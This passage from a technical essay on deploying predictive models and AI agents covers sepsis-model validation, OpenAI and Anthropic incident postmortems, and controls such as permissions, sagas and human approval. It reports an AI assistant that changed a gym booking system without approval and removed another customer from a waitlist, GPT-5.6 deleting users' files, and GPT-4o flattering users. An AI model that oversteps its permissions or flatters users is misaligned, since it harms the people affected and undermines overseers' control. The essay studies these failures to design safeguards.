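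*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside validations with results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. TechTarget describes a review by Northwell Health researchers that found an average of 0.65.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems while the old version still ran silently. The new version was better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

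The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely between hospitals. It was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

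The new version's alerts could also have influenced the test, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem with a shadow run at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, in which clinicians never saw the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 under the same general definition of sepsis and between 0.85 and 0.94 under two others.

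By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original. A hospital that has not measured a model's performance itself has little reason to withdraw it if it appears to be running normally.

### Seven faults in language-model services

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of faults in their own services. OpenAI's account concerns an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it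 anyway.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

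Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three bugs in the software that runs its Claude models intermittently made the models worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third disrupted how Claude chose its next word. Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a canary release.

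The third account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in March and April 2026. Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, introduced a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, and told it to keep its answers short. The changes were in the harness and its settings, and customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

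| Fault | Began | Checks it passed | Who noticed | Time to reversal | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | April 24, 2025 | Offline and safety evaluations, A/B test | Some testers had doubts; OpenAI confirmed the fault after release, partly from user feedback | About 5 days | A new prompt, then the previous model |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Anthropic's usual checks | Users | 30 days, longer on some platforms | Corrected routing |
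| Stray characters appeared in answers | August 25, 2025 | Anthropic's usual checks | Anthropic, after user complaints | 8 days | The previous configuration |
| Claude sometimes lost the likeliest next word | August 25 or 26, 2025 | Anthropic's usual checks | Anthropic for one model, users for another | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | The previous code, then a more exact method |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | Internal evaluations, which showed a slight loss | Users | 34 days | The previous setting |
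| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Code reviews, automated tests, use by staff | Users | 15 days | Corrected code |
| Claude Code kept answers too short | April 16, 2026 | Several weeks of internal tests | Anthropic, after user complaints | 4 days | The previous prompt |

Only the first of these faults was in a model's weights. Restoring an older model would not have fixed the other six, and in the last case Anthropic found that the prompt also made the previous model, Opus 4.6, worse. As in the Google pipeline, most of the faults came from the software around the model.

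### Changes that interact

OpenAI tested each part of its GPT-4o update separately, and each looked beneficial, but it suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. OpenAI trains the model to produce answers that score higher on several reward signals, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

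An invented example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points less than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points more on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery's advantage is:

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

One change raises w from 0 to 0.25. Flattery's advantage is then −0.75, so training still favours honesty and the change passes its test. A second change of the same size also passes when tested alone. Together they raise w to 0.5 and the advantage to +0.5, so training favours flattery. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of entanglement, which only a test of the combined model can reveal.

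Anthropic's word-choice bug arose when engineers replaced an old workaround with a new fix. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picks from the likeliest. On Google's TPU chips, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was likeliest, and that token sometimes dropped off the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

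But the workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. They eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

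The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, which happened to send many more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of the model's requests. A canary for the original change could not have measured this increase, because it depended on a change made three weeks later.

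Anthropic now plans to test prompts by removing one line at a time and measuring the effect. This is a good way to find a single harmful line, but it can miss two lines that are harmful only together. A 40-line prompt requires 40 such tests, while testing every pair would require 780.

### Averages that hide the affected users

The routing bug was serious for some users despite the 0.8% figure because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too. Suppose 100 users each send 100 requests and 80 of the 10,000 (0.8%) go wrong. If the errors are independent, about 55 users get at least one bad answer, and most of those get only one or two. If the errors are as sticky as possible, one user gets all 80.

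About 30% of Anthropic's Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests also varied by cloud platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Some users therefore complained loudly while others saw nothing wrong, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning also affected only some sessions. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code cleared it again at every later turn. The agent then repeatedly lost the record of what it was doing, but developers who worked without long breaks never triggered the bug.

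An average over all patients can also make a medical model look more accurate than it is for some of them. In the test at Mass General Brigham, 68% of the patients came to the emergency department and went home. Most were clearly at low risk, and including them raised the overall AUROC to 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is more useful to a doctor on a ward. The original Epic model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

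A team can fix this by measuring each group separately, but it has to think of the right groups first. It is unlikely to choose "sessions that have been idle for an hour" before somebody has found the bug. Breaking results down by server type, platform and software version is more realistic, because the team already records these or can easily add them.

### Measures that were missing or too weak

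OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured it. The A/B test couldn't fill the gap because it relied on signals such as user ratings and preferences, and the update had been partly trained on user ratings. If people tend to like flattery, the training and the test will both reward it. Pollanen calculated that extra tests can be almost worthless when checks make the same mistake, as these two did.

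The expert testers were the most independent check, and OpenAI has since said it should have paid more attention to them. That is probably right, but it's easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about every second update, blocking a release whenever they object would hold up half of all updates.

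OpenAI now treats behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a release and is adding tests for sycophancy. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. Their comments would be more detailed than a thumbs-up, but they may not resemble the users most at risk from a flattering model.

Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a line of code and the model repairs it in the next step, a test that checks only the finished program still passes, as in the experiment with outdated instruction files. Anthropic has now added a test for unexpected characters, which is far simpler than a benchmark and would have been more useful here.

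The reasoning bug also caused cache misses. Each time the harness deleted part of the conversation, the next request no longer matched the stored copy, so the system had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Tracking cache misses for each software version might have shown a sudden rise and revealed the bug sooner than any evaluation of Claude's code.

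Small losses of quality are hard to measure even with the right evaluation. The first evaluations of the instruction to keep answers short showed no loss, but one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. If this means that the success rate fell from 80% to 77% of tasks, detecting the drop reliably would take about 2,900 tasks per version, by the formula for canary size. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a benchmark of a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

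The lower reasoning setting is a different kind of failure, because Anthropic did measure the loss. In its tests, the setting made answers slightly less intelligent and much faster. Anthropic judged this worthwhile, but users disagreed. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. No offline evaluation could have settled whether users would prefer faster or more intelligent answers, though asking them directly during a gradual release might have.

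### Users noticed first

In both of Anthropic's cases, complaints began well before the company understood the problem. Users started reporting worse answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. In 2026, it began looking into complaints in early March and made the last correction on April 20. Both times, the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback.

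OpenAI recognised its fault only about two days after full release. This fault was easier to detect than Anthropic's because the sycophantic model reached everyone at once and anyone could see the flattery in an everyday conversation. Anthropic's faults affected different users at different times and often looked like ordinary mistakes.

Several things kept Anthropic's engineers from seeing what users saw. Privacy rules limit their access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. In 2026, some staff were using a test version of Claude Code instead of the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of their sessions. The search for the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

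OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an investigation prompted by public complaints around the launch of a new model that September, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. One of the team's first steps was to improve the feedback command so that users could choose a category and add details. Such reports are more useful if they also record the software version and server, because engineers can then see whether the complaints have something in common.

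The reports available from later in 2026 are much shorter, enough to alert customers to a problem but too brief to teach other engineers much. In May, the head of Codex announced that his team had found and fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5. According to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, an article on the minor news site AIScroll, OpenAI didn't say what the issues were or publish a formal postmortem. In July, a brief statement, quoted in Willison (2026), explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files. On October 27, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of its API, but the first notice gave no cause.

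### What published reports leave out

A company that reports on its own failure decides what to publish and has a reputation to protect. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders can't check this from its report. It also says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Neither company estimates the harm its faults caused, such as how many people made a bad decision after GPT-4o encouraged them. The Epic studies are stronger evidence in this respect because outside researchers compared the scores with patients' records.

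Incident reports also make checks look worse than they are. Suppose 20 of a company's releases are faulty and its checks stop 18 of them. The other two cause incidents, and in both reports, the release passed every check. Someone who reads only these reports might conclude that the checks are useless, although they caught 90% of the faulty releases.

The same problem applies to causes. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, but many successful updates probably do too. To find out whether combined updates are riskier, somebody would have to compare their failure rate with that of single changes, which requires records of successful releases.

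It is also hard to tell whether the promised improvements work. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems. Three more faults reached users six months later, but they were in Claude Code's harness and settings, which evaluations of the models alone would not cover. Any faults the new evaluations stopped would also not appear in a public report. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations, gradual releases and soak periods for any change that might make Claude Code less capable.

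## From predictions to actions: which practices carry over to agents

Agents need most of the older practices, but several have to cover more, and two of them do not account for the damage an action has done or could do. OpenAI and Anthropic ended most of their incidents by correcting a prompt, a setting or some code, but such fixes could not have restored the files that GPT-5.6 deleted for some users.

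| Practice | For a fraud model | For a fraud agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | Weights, feature code, thresholds | Also prompts, memory, tools and permissions | Yes |
| Integration test | From raw data to a live score | From an alert to a frozen account, in a copy of the live system | Yes |
| Logs | Inputs, scores, model version | Also every tool call, its result and any approval | Yes |
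| Input schema | Feature values | The contents of each tool call | With changes |
| Offline accuracy | One score against one label | Whole runs and the state they leave behind | With changes |
| Canary release | Limits how many payments a bad model scores | Limits how many customers the agent serves, but not the size of one action | Not by itself |
| Model rollback | Corrects future scores | Corrects future actions, but not past ones | Not for external effects |

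### Versions, integration tests and logs

Version control has to cover the harness, which can change results as much as the model can. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. A team that changes only the harness should therefore test the agent again.

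*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model version, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded faults after each update. The new version passes if a separate validator accepts its decisions, even if their wording has changed. The tutorial also treats the output format as a fixed contract, because an update is more likely to break the format than the reasoning. If the bank's agent starts writing "accountId" instead of "account_id", a simple automatic check can catch the change.

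Integration tests carry over with help from mocking, an old technique in which a test replaces one component with a stand-in that gives fixed responses. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), at BMW and Amazon Web Services, use it in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* to make the language model's behaviour repeatable. The bank could use a stand-in that always asks to close an account, and check that the harness blocks the request every time. This tests the harness but not the real model's choices. To test those, the bank needs full runs in a copy of the live system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends checking the files, records and outside services the agent touched during such runs, as well as its final output.

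Agents need logs as much as predictive models do, but their logs are harder to use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance by six cyber-security agencies from five countries. It points out that long chains of reasoning and repeated context produce very large logs, which makes the useful parts hard to find. It also recommends denying agents write access to logs, which would stop a faulty agent from altering the record of its own actions.

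### From single answers to whole runs

An input schema can reject a negative payment or an unknown country code. For an agent, each tool call should have a similar check. Before the bank's harness freezes an account, it can confirm that the account exists and belongs to the customer named in the alert. But a valid tool call can still be a bad choice, for example if the evidence justified only phoning the customer. The Digital Transformation Agency therefore requires Australian government agencies to test both whether an agent chooses the right tool and whether it supplies the right parameters.

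Checking calls one at a time can also miss a harmful combination. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. The agent may have permission for both actions, but together they could leak the material. To catch this, the check before sending has to account for what the agent has already read.

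Offline accuracy tests need a larger change because a run may have several acceptable outcomes and many ways to reach them. The bank can define the final states it would accept, such as one in which the right account is frozen, its owner has been sent one email and no other account has changed. The last condition is easy to forget, and without it an agent that froze three extra accounts would pass. The test also has to examine the steps the agent took, because some faults, such as reading another customer's payments for no reason, don't change the final state.

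Even a test of the final state can be too easy to pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged. Running a do-nothing agent through the bank's own tests would show what score an agent can get without doing any work.

### Success per step and success per run

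If every step of a run has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is:

P(run succeeds) = pⁿ

If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps correctly (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
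|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

These figures are one argument for short runs, like the limit of ten steps that Pan and colleagues found in most of the agents they surveyed. They are often too pessimistic, however, because agents can notice mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes:

P(run succeeds) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

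With p = 0.99 and r = 0.8, each step leaves an unrepaired error 0.2% of the time, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises to about 90%. A coding agent can often repair its mistakes because failed tests reveal them and it can edit the code again. The bank's agent can't unsend an email to the wrong customer, even if it notices the mistake just as quickly.

An agent's errors are rarely independent. A misread payment history can spoil every later step, so errors tend to cluster in a few runs. In the extreme case, 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never do. Success per step is still 99%, but 99% of runs succeed instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent. A team therefore has to measure whole runs, because it can't work out an agent's reliability from its average success per step.

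The bank also has to repeat its tests, because an agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice. Suppose an agent attempts 100 test tasks once each and completes 60. It might always succeed at those 60 and always fail at the other 40, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. If it attempted each task three times, it would complete 60 tasks all three times in the first case, but only about 22 (100 × 0.6³) in the second. The bank could safely give the consistent agent the kinds of task it always completes, but it would have to check all the work of the other one.

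Detecting rare mistakes takes far more runs. If an agent freezes the wrong account once in 100 runs, there is a 60% chance that it will not happen in 50 test runs. The bank would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and about 3,000 if it happened once in 1,000 runs.

### How well model-based graders match people

A program can check whether an account is frozen but not whether the agent explained the freeze clearly, so many teams use another language model to grade qualities like clarity. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) examines graders at Meta for agents that talk to businesses' customers. Each grader answers a narrow question, such as whether the agent invented a fact, and fixed rules combine the answers into a verdict on the conversation.

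Luo and Gao compared the verdicts with labels from independent audits, using the net detection rate:

net detection rate = share of real failures flagged − share of other conversations flagged

A perfect grader scores 1, and one that flags conversations at random scores about 0. They measured it separately for failures the agent could have avoided and failures caused by information the business had never supplied:

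| Type of failure | Initial audit | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Final audit | Human comparison at the final audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable by the agent | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Missing business information | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

Meta had been using the graders for more than a year before the initial audit, and each grader's measures had looked acceptable. But in that audit, their combined verdict was no better than chance at finding avoidable failures. By the final audit, it performed close to the human level on those failures and above it on missing information.

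A low net detection rate hides improvements in the agent. If the grader's error rates stay the same, the change in the measured failure rate equals the true change multiplied by the net detection rate. Suppose the bank cuts its agent's true failure rate from 20% to 10%. With a net detection rate of 0.55, the measured failure rate would fall by 5.5 percentage points, while with a net detection rate of −0.022 it would barely change.

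Combining people and graders gave the most accurate results. In Meta's combined process, a person and the grader label each conversation separately, and a stronger reviewer settles any disagreement. For one agent, this was 82.1% accurate at judging whether the agent had completed the customer's task, compared with 75.6% for the grader alone and 67.9% for people alone. For another agent, the combined process was 81.7% accurate, compared with 75.0% for either alone. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals. Meta also changed its guidelines, graders and reviewer training during the same period, so we can't tell from the study which change helped. The gains also levelled off. Even the combined process got about 18% of cases wrong, which is too many for it to be the only check before an irreversible action.

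Few evaluations measure their graders this carefully. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents in Caban's survey, 26 did not report chance-corrected agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may differ in the whole field. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends validating the assessment procedure as well as the agent.

### What a rollback leaves behind

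*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context and beliefs, which the harness can always restore by deleting the later part of the context, from the state of the world, which the harness can restore only for some actions. Rolling back the model leaves the state of the world unchanged. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, makes the same point about agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. Restoring such an agent's old configuration cannot undo an irreversible action.

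Restoring the agent's own state can add to the damage. Suppose the bank's agent pays a €200 refund and then crashes, and the harness resumes it from a checkpoint saved just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of the refund, so it pays again. The bank can prevent this by keeping a list of completed external actions outside the checkpoint and checking that list before every retry. It can also give each refund a unique number so that the payment system rejects a duplicate.

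### Why a small canary can do large damage

A canary release limits harm less reliably for an agent than for a predictive model. A fraud model's wrong prediction usually affects one payment, so a canary with 1% of the payments can cause only about 1% of the harm of a full release. An agent's actions vary much more in how many accounts they affect. Suppose a new agent handles 100 of the day's 10,000 alerts. If it wrongly freezes one account for each alert, it affects 100 accounts. But if one tool call omits the account number and the tool treats that as "all accounts", the agent could freeze 200,000.

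A smaller canary would make this mistake less likely but no less harmful. The bank needs limits inside the tool, such as one account per call and 20 freezes an hour, that apply whatever the agent requests. Lonkar recommends a canary only after the new version has passed mandatory checks, including checks on its permissions. The canary is still useful for finding common faults, such as frequent misreading of dates.

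### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

The bank can choose controls for each action based on how easily it could undo that action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, from R0 to R4. R0 includes read-only actions, such as looking up a payment. R1 means the agent can restore the previous state exactly. R2 allows a limited difference from that state, such as a small cancellation fee, if the person responsible accepts it. R3 includes destructive changes inside a closed system. R4 includes anything sent to outsiders and any action the classifier doesn't recognise.

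R1 has three requirements. A complete record of the previous state must exist, the agent must already have permission to restore that state, and the change must not have been seen or acted on by any outsider. An edit to a private file can meet all three if the harness saves a copy first. Freezing a bank account may fail the third, even though the bank can unfreeze it a minute later, because a shop may already have refused the customer's card.

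How reversible a task is depends on the tools available and on what other people change in the meantime. *Revisable by Design* holds that the tools determine reversibility, so a team can know it before the agent starts. That is useful for planning, but Waghmare and Sufi show that restoring a saved file can erase a colleague's later edits. The harness should therefore restore the saved copy only if nobody has edited the file since, and otherwise try to merge the changes or ask a person.

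Assigning tools to classes also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system. Of the 148 ratings Sufi approved, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about which side effects to count, such as a notification that a change triggers automatically. A team that adopts the classes should decide which side effects count before rating its tools, and use the stricter class when in doubt.

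### Limited permissions and dry runs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The joint guidance applies this to how long access lasts as well as which tools the agent can use, and recommends temporary credentials that expire when the task is complete. It also recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user in Australia changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, 2026). The user hadn't asked for either action, but the gym's system evidently allowed both. Permissions therefore have to restrict what an agent can do even on small tasks, because instructions alone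 may not stop it. In response to the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and online services. It proposes increasing levels of autonomy, each with its own permitted tools and compulsory checks. An agent at a middle level can draft a change but not apply it. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes.

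The bank could use the middle level for a dry run. For a month, the agent would write down which accounts it would freeze, and investigators would compare its choices with their own. Like a shadow run, the dry run can't show how customers would react. The bank could then let the agent freeze accounts for an hour at a time, and later for longer. The joint guidance recommends increasing an agent's access gradually like this, and reducing it again if the agent fails.

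### Compensation and the saga model

Some harmful actions will get past these limits, and others will become harmful only because a later step fails. For the second case, agent designers have borrowed an idea that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987 for databases. An ordinary database transaction either completes or leaves no trace, but it may lock records until it finishes. This is impractical for a long task, and an agent can't lock the records of an airline and a hotel anyway. A saga instead divides the task into steps that take effect one by one, and pairs each step T with a compensation C. If the step after Tₖ fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

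T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent is booking a trip and the third step fails:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| T₁: book a flight for €300 | Succeeds |
| T₂: book a hotel for €400 | Succeeds |
| T₃: hire a car | Fails because no cars are left |
| C₂: cancel the hotel | The hotel refunds €400 |
| C₁: cancel the flight | The airline refunds €260 and keeps a €40 fee |

The traveller ends up with no bookings and €40 less than before, so compensation offset the first two steps without restoring the original state. The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, for example, cancelling the flight first might have raised the hotel's price.

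The car booking needs no compensation because it never took effect. But if the hire company's website had simply stopped responding, the booking might still have gone through. The agent would have to check before doing anything else, or the traveller might pay for a car in a city they never visit.

Compensations can fail too. If the hotel's website is down, the agent has to retry the cancellation later, so cancelling twice must have the same effect as cancelling once. Steps that have no compensation should come last. If the flight is non-refundable, the agent should buy it only after securing the hotel and the car.

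*POLAR* (2026) compares several systems that apply these ideas to agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensations while planning the task. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, and a separate agent reverses them if the situation gets worse. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before the action, so a person can inspect them before approving it. This seems the most useful arrangement for risky actions, because the reviewer can see, for example, that an email has no recovery step.

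A model can write a plausible compensation that doesn't work, and the bank might not find out until it needs to use it. To test the recovery beforehand, the bank can run the agent in a copy of its live systems, stop it after each step in turn, run the recovery and look for accounts in the wrong state. For instance, stopping the agent after the freeze but before the email would test whether the recovery releases the account without apologising for an email the customer never received.

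### When approval becomes a habit

The official guidance recommends human approval for actions that would be costly or difficult to reverse. Under the joint guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. One objection is that people who approve hundreds of harmless requests will stop reading them. IMDA, the Singapore agency that developed the country's governance framework for agents, calls this problem automation bias, which Fintech News Singapore explains as too much trust in a system that has been reliable in the past. A more reliable agent can therefore make its reviewers less careful, and IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

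Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attacks and counted how often their system would have asked for approval. It would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, an agent that handled 300 fraud alerts a day would produce about 470 approval requests. If one request in 200 were wrong, reviewers would have to find two or three bad ones each day.

IMDA proposes requiring approval only at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. But asking less often is hard. In the same runs, a simple rule that asked before every change would have produced 1,895 requests, nine fewer than the five classes did. The classes did choose better moments to ask, and would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a specific action, compared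 with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a website as a possible leak. Saving copies of files, so that edits to them no longer needed approval, removed only one request from the runs without attacks. The runs came from an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody approved or refused anything, so the experiment can't show how carefully people would have read the requests.

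The bank could check how carefully its reviewers examine requests by adapting Meta's process for checking graders. Meta puts unannounced test cases with known answers into its reviewers' normal work. The bank could add, say, 20 faulty requests a month that the harness will never carry out. If reviewers refuse only 12 of them, approval stops about 60% of such mistakes. Meta also has the first reviewer decide before seeing the grader's verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence them. The bank could similarly show reviewers the evidence for a freeze before the agent's recommendation.

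The bank can also replace some approvals with other controls. Tallam lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pausing it, passing it to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the request, deferring it and reversing it. The harness could freeze only online payments until an investigator has looked at the case, or hold each email for ten minutes so somebody can cancel it. Reviewers would then have more time for the few actions that the bank cannot limit or undo.

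## Agent recovery: benchmark results and reports from use

Researchers have built experimental systems that delay an agent's actions, as the bank's harness might hold an email for ten minutes. Other systems reverse an agent's completed actions or restore its files after a crash. These systems do well on benchmarks, but public reports of recovery in everyday use mostly describe partial success or failure.

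### Holding actions back until the task is complete

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool, which specifies how Atomix should treat the tool's actions. Atomix immediately carries out reversible actions, such as booking a refundable hotel. It postpones irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and edits to local files, and it tells the agent that the email is in a queue. Once the task is complete and no earlier unfinished work can still affect the same records, Atomix makes the edits and sends the email. If a step fails, it compensates for the actions it has already carried out, for example by cancelling the hotel, and discards the email.

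The main test used customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. The researchers made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before taking effect, and others took effect but returned no answer. At the highest fault rate, each call had a 30% chance of failing, so an agent that made ten calls had a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of avoiding a fault. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes.

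Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 runs (57%), while six alternatives, including ordinary compensation, succeeded in 0% to 7%. But a simpler method, which restores a checkpoint and repeats the calls, succeeded in 16 of 30, so Atomix's extra mechanisms made no clear difference to the success rate compared with that method.

A second test showed what the extra machinery is for. In 500 trials, an agent prepared an email during a task that then had to be abandoned, so the email should never have gone out:

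| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating calls | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |

Compensation can't unsend an email, and repeating a call can send it again. Atomix and two older methods sent no emails by mistake, but the older methods needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Every method sent all the emails it should have, so Atomix didn't avoid mistakes by blocking all emails.

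In the last row of the table, one wrong classification removed most of the protection, which is a risk for anyone who adopts such a system. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is sensible. If the bank's agent addresses an email to the wrong customer and then finishes its task normally, Atomix will send the email unless the bank has added its own check. If a task ends with two emails, the first may go out before the second fails.

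In a harder test, four agents worked on two shared orders, and a fault occurred at 30% of the points where one could be injected. Atomix finished cleanly in 65% of runs, three alternatives in 62% or 63%, and the rest in 17% to 25%. The researchers chose this fault rate to stress the systems and wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the results can't be used to predict how often any of the methods would fail at a real company.

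*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds outward-facing actions in an outbox. It records which earlier results each action depends on. This helps it detect violations that aren't visible in any single step, such as the leak of confidential material in Tallam's example.

### Compensating for completed steps

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets an agent's actions take effect immediately and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then uses a language model to look for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, RAC runs compensations, which are actions that undo the earlier ones, in reverse order and reports to the agent what it has undone. A developer can list the compensations in advance or let a language model find them.

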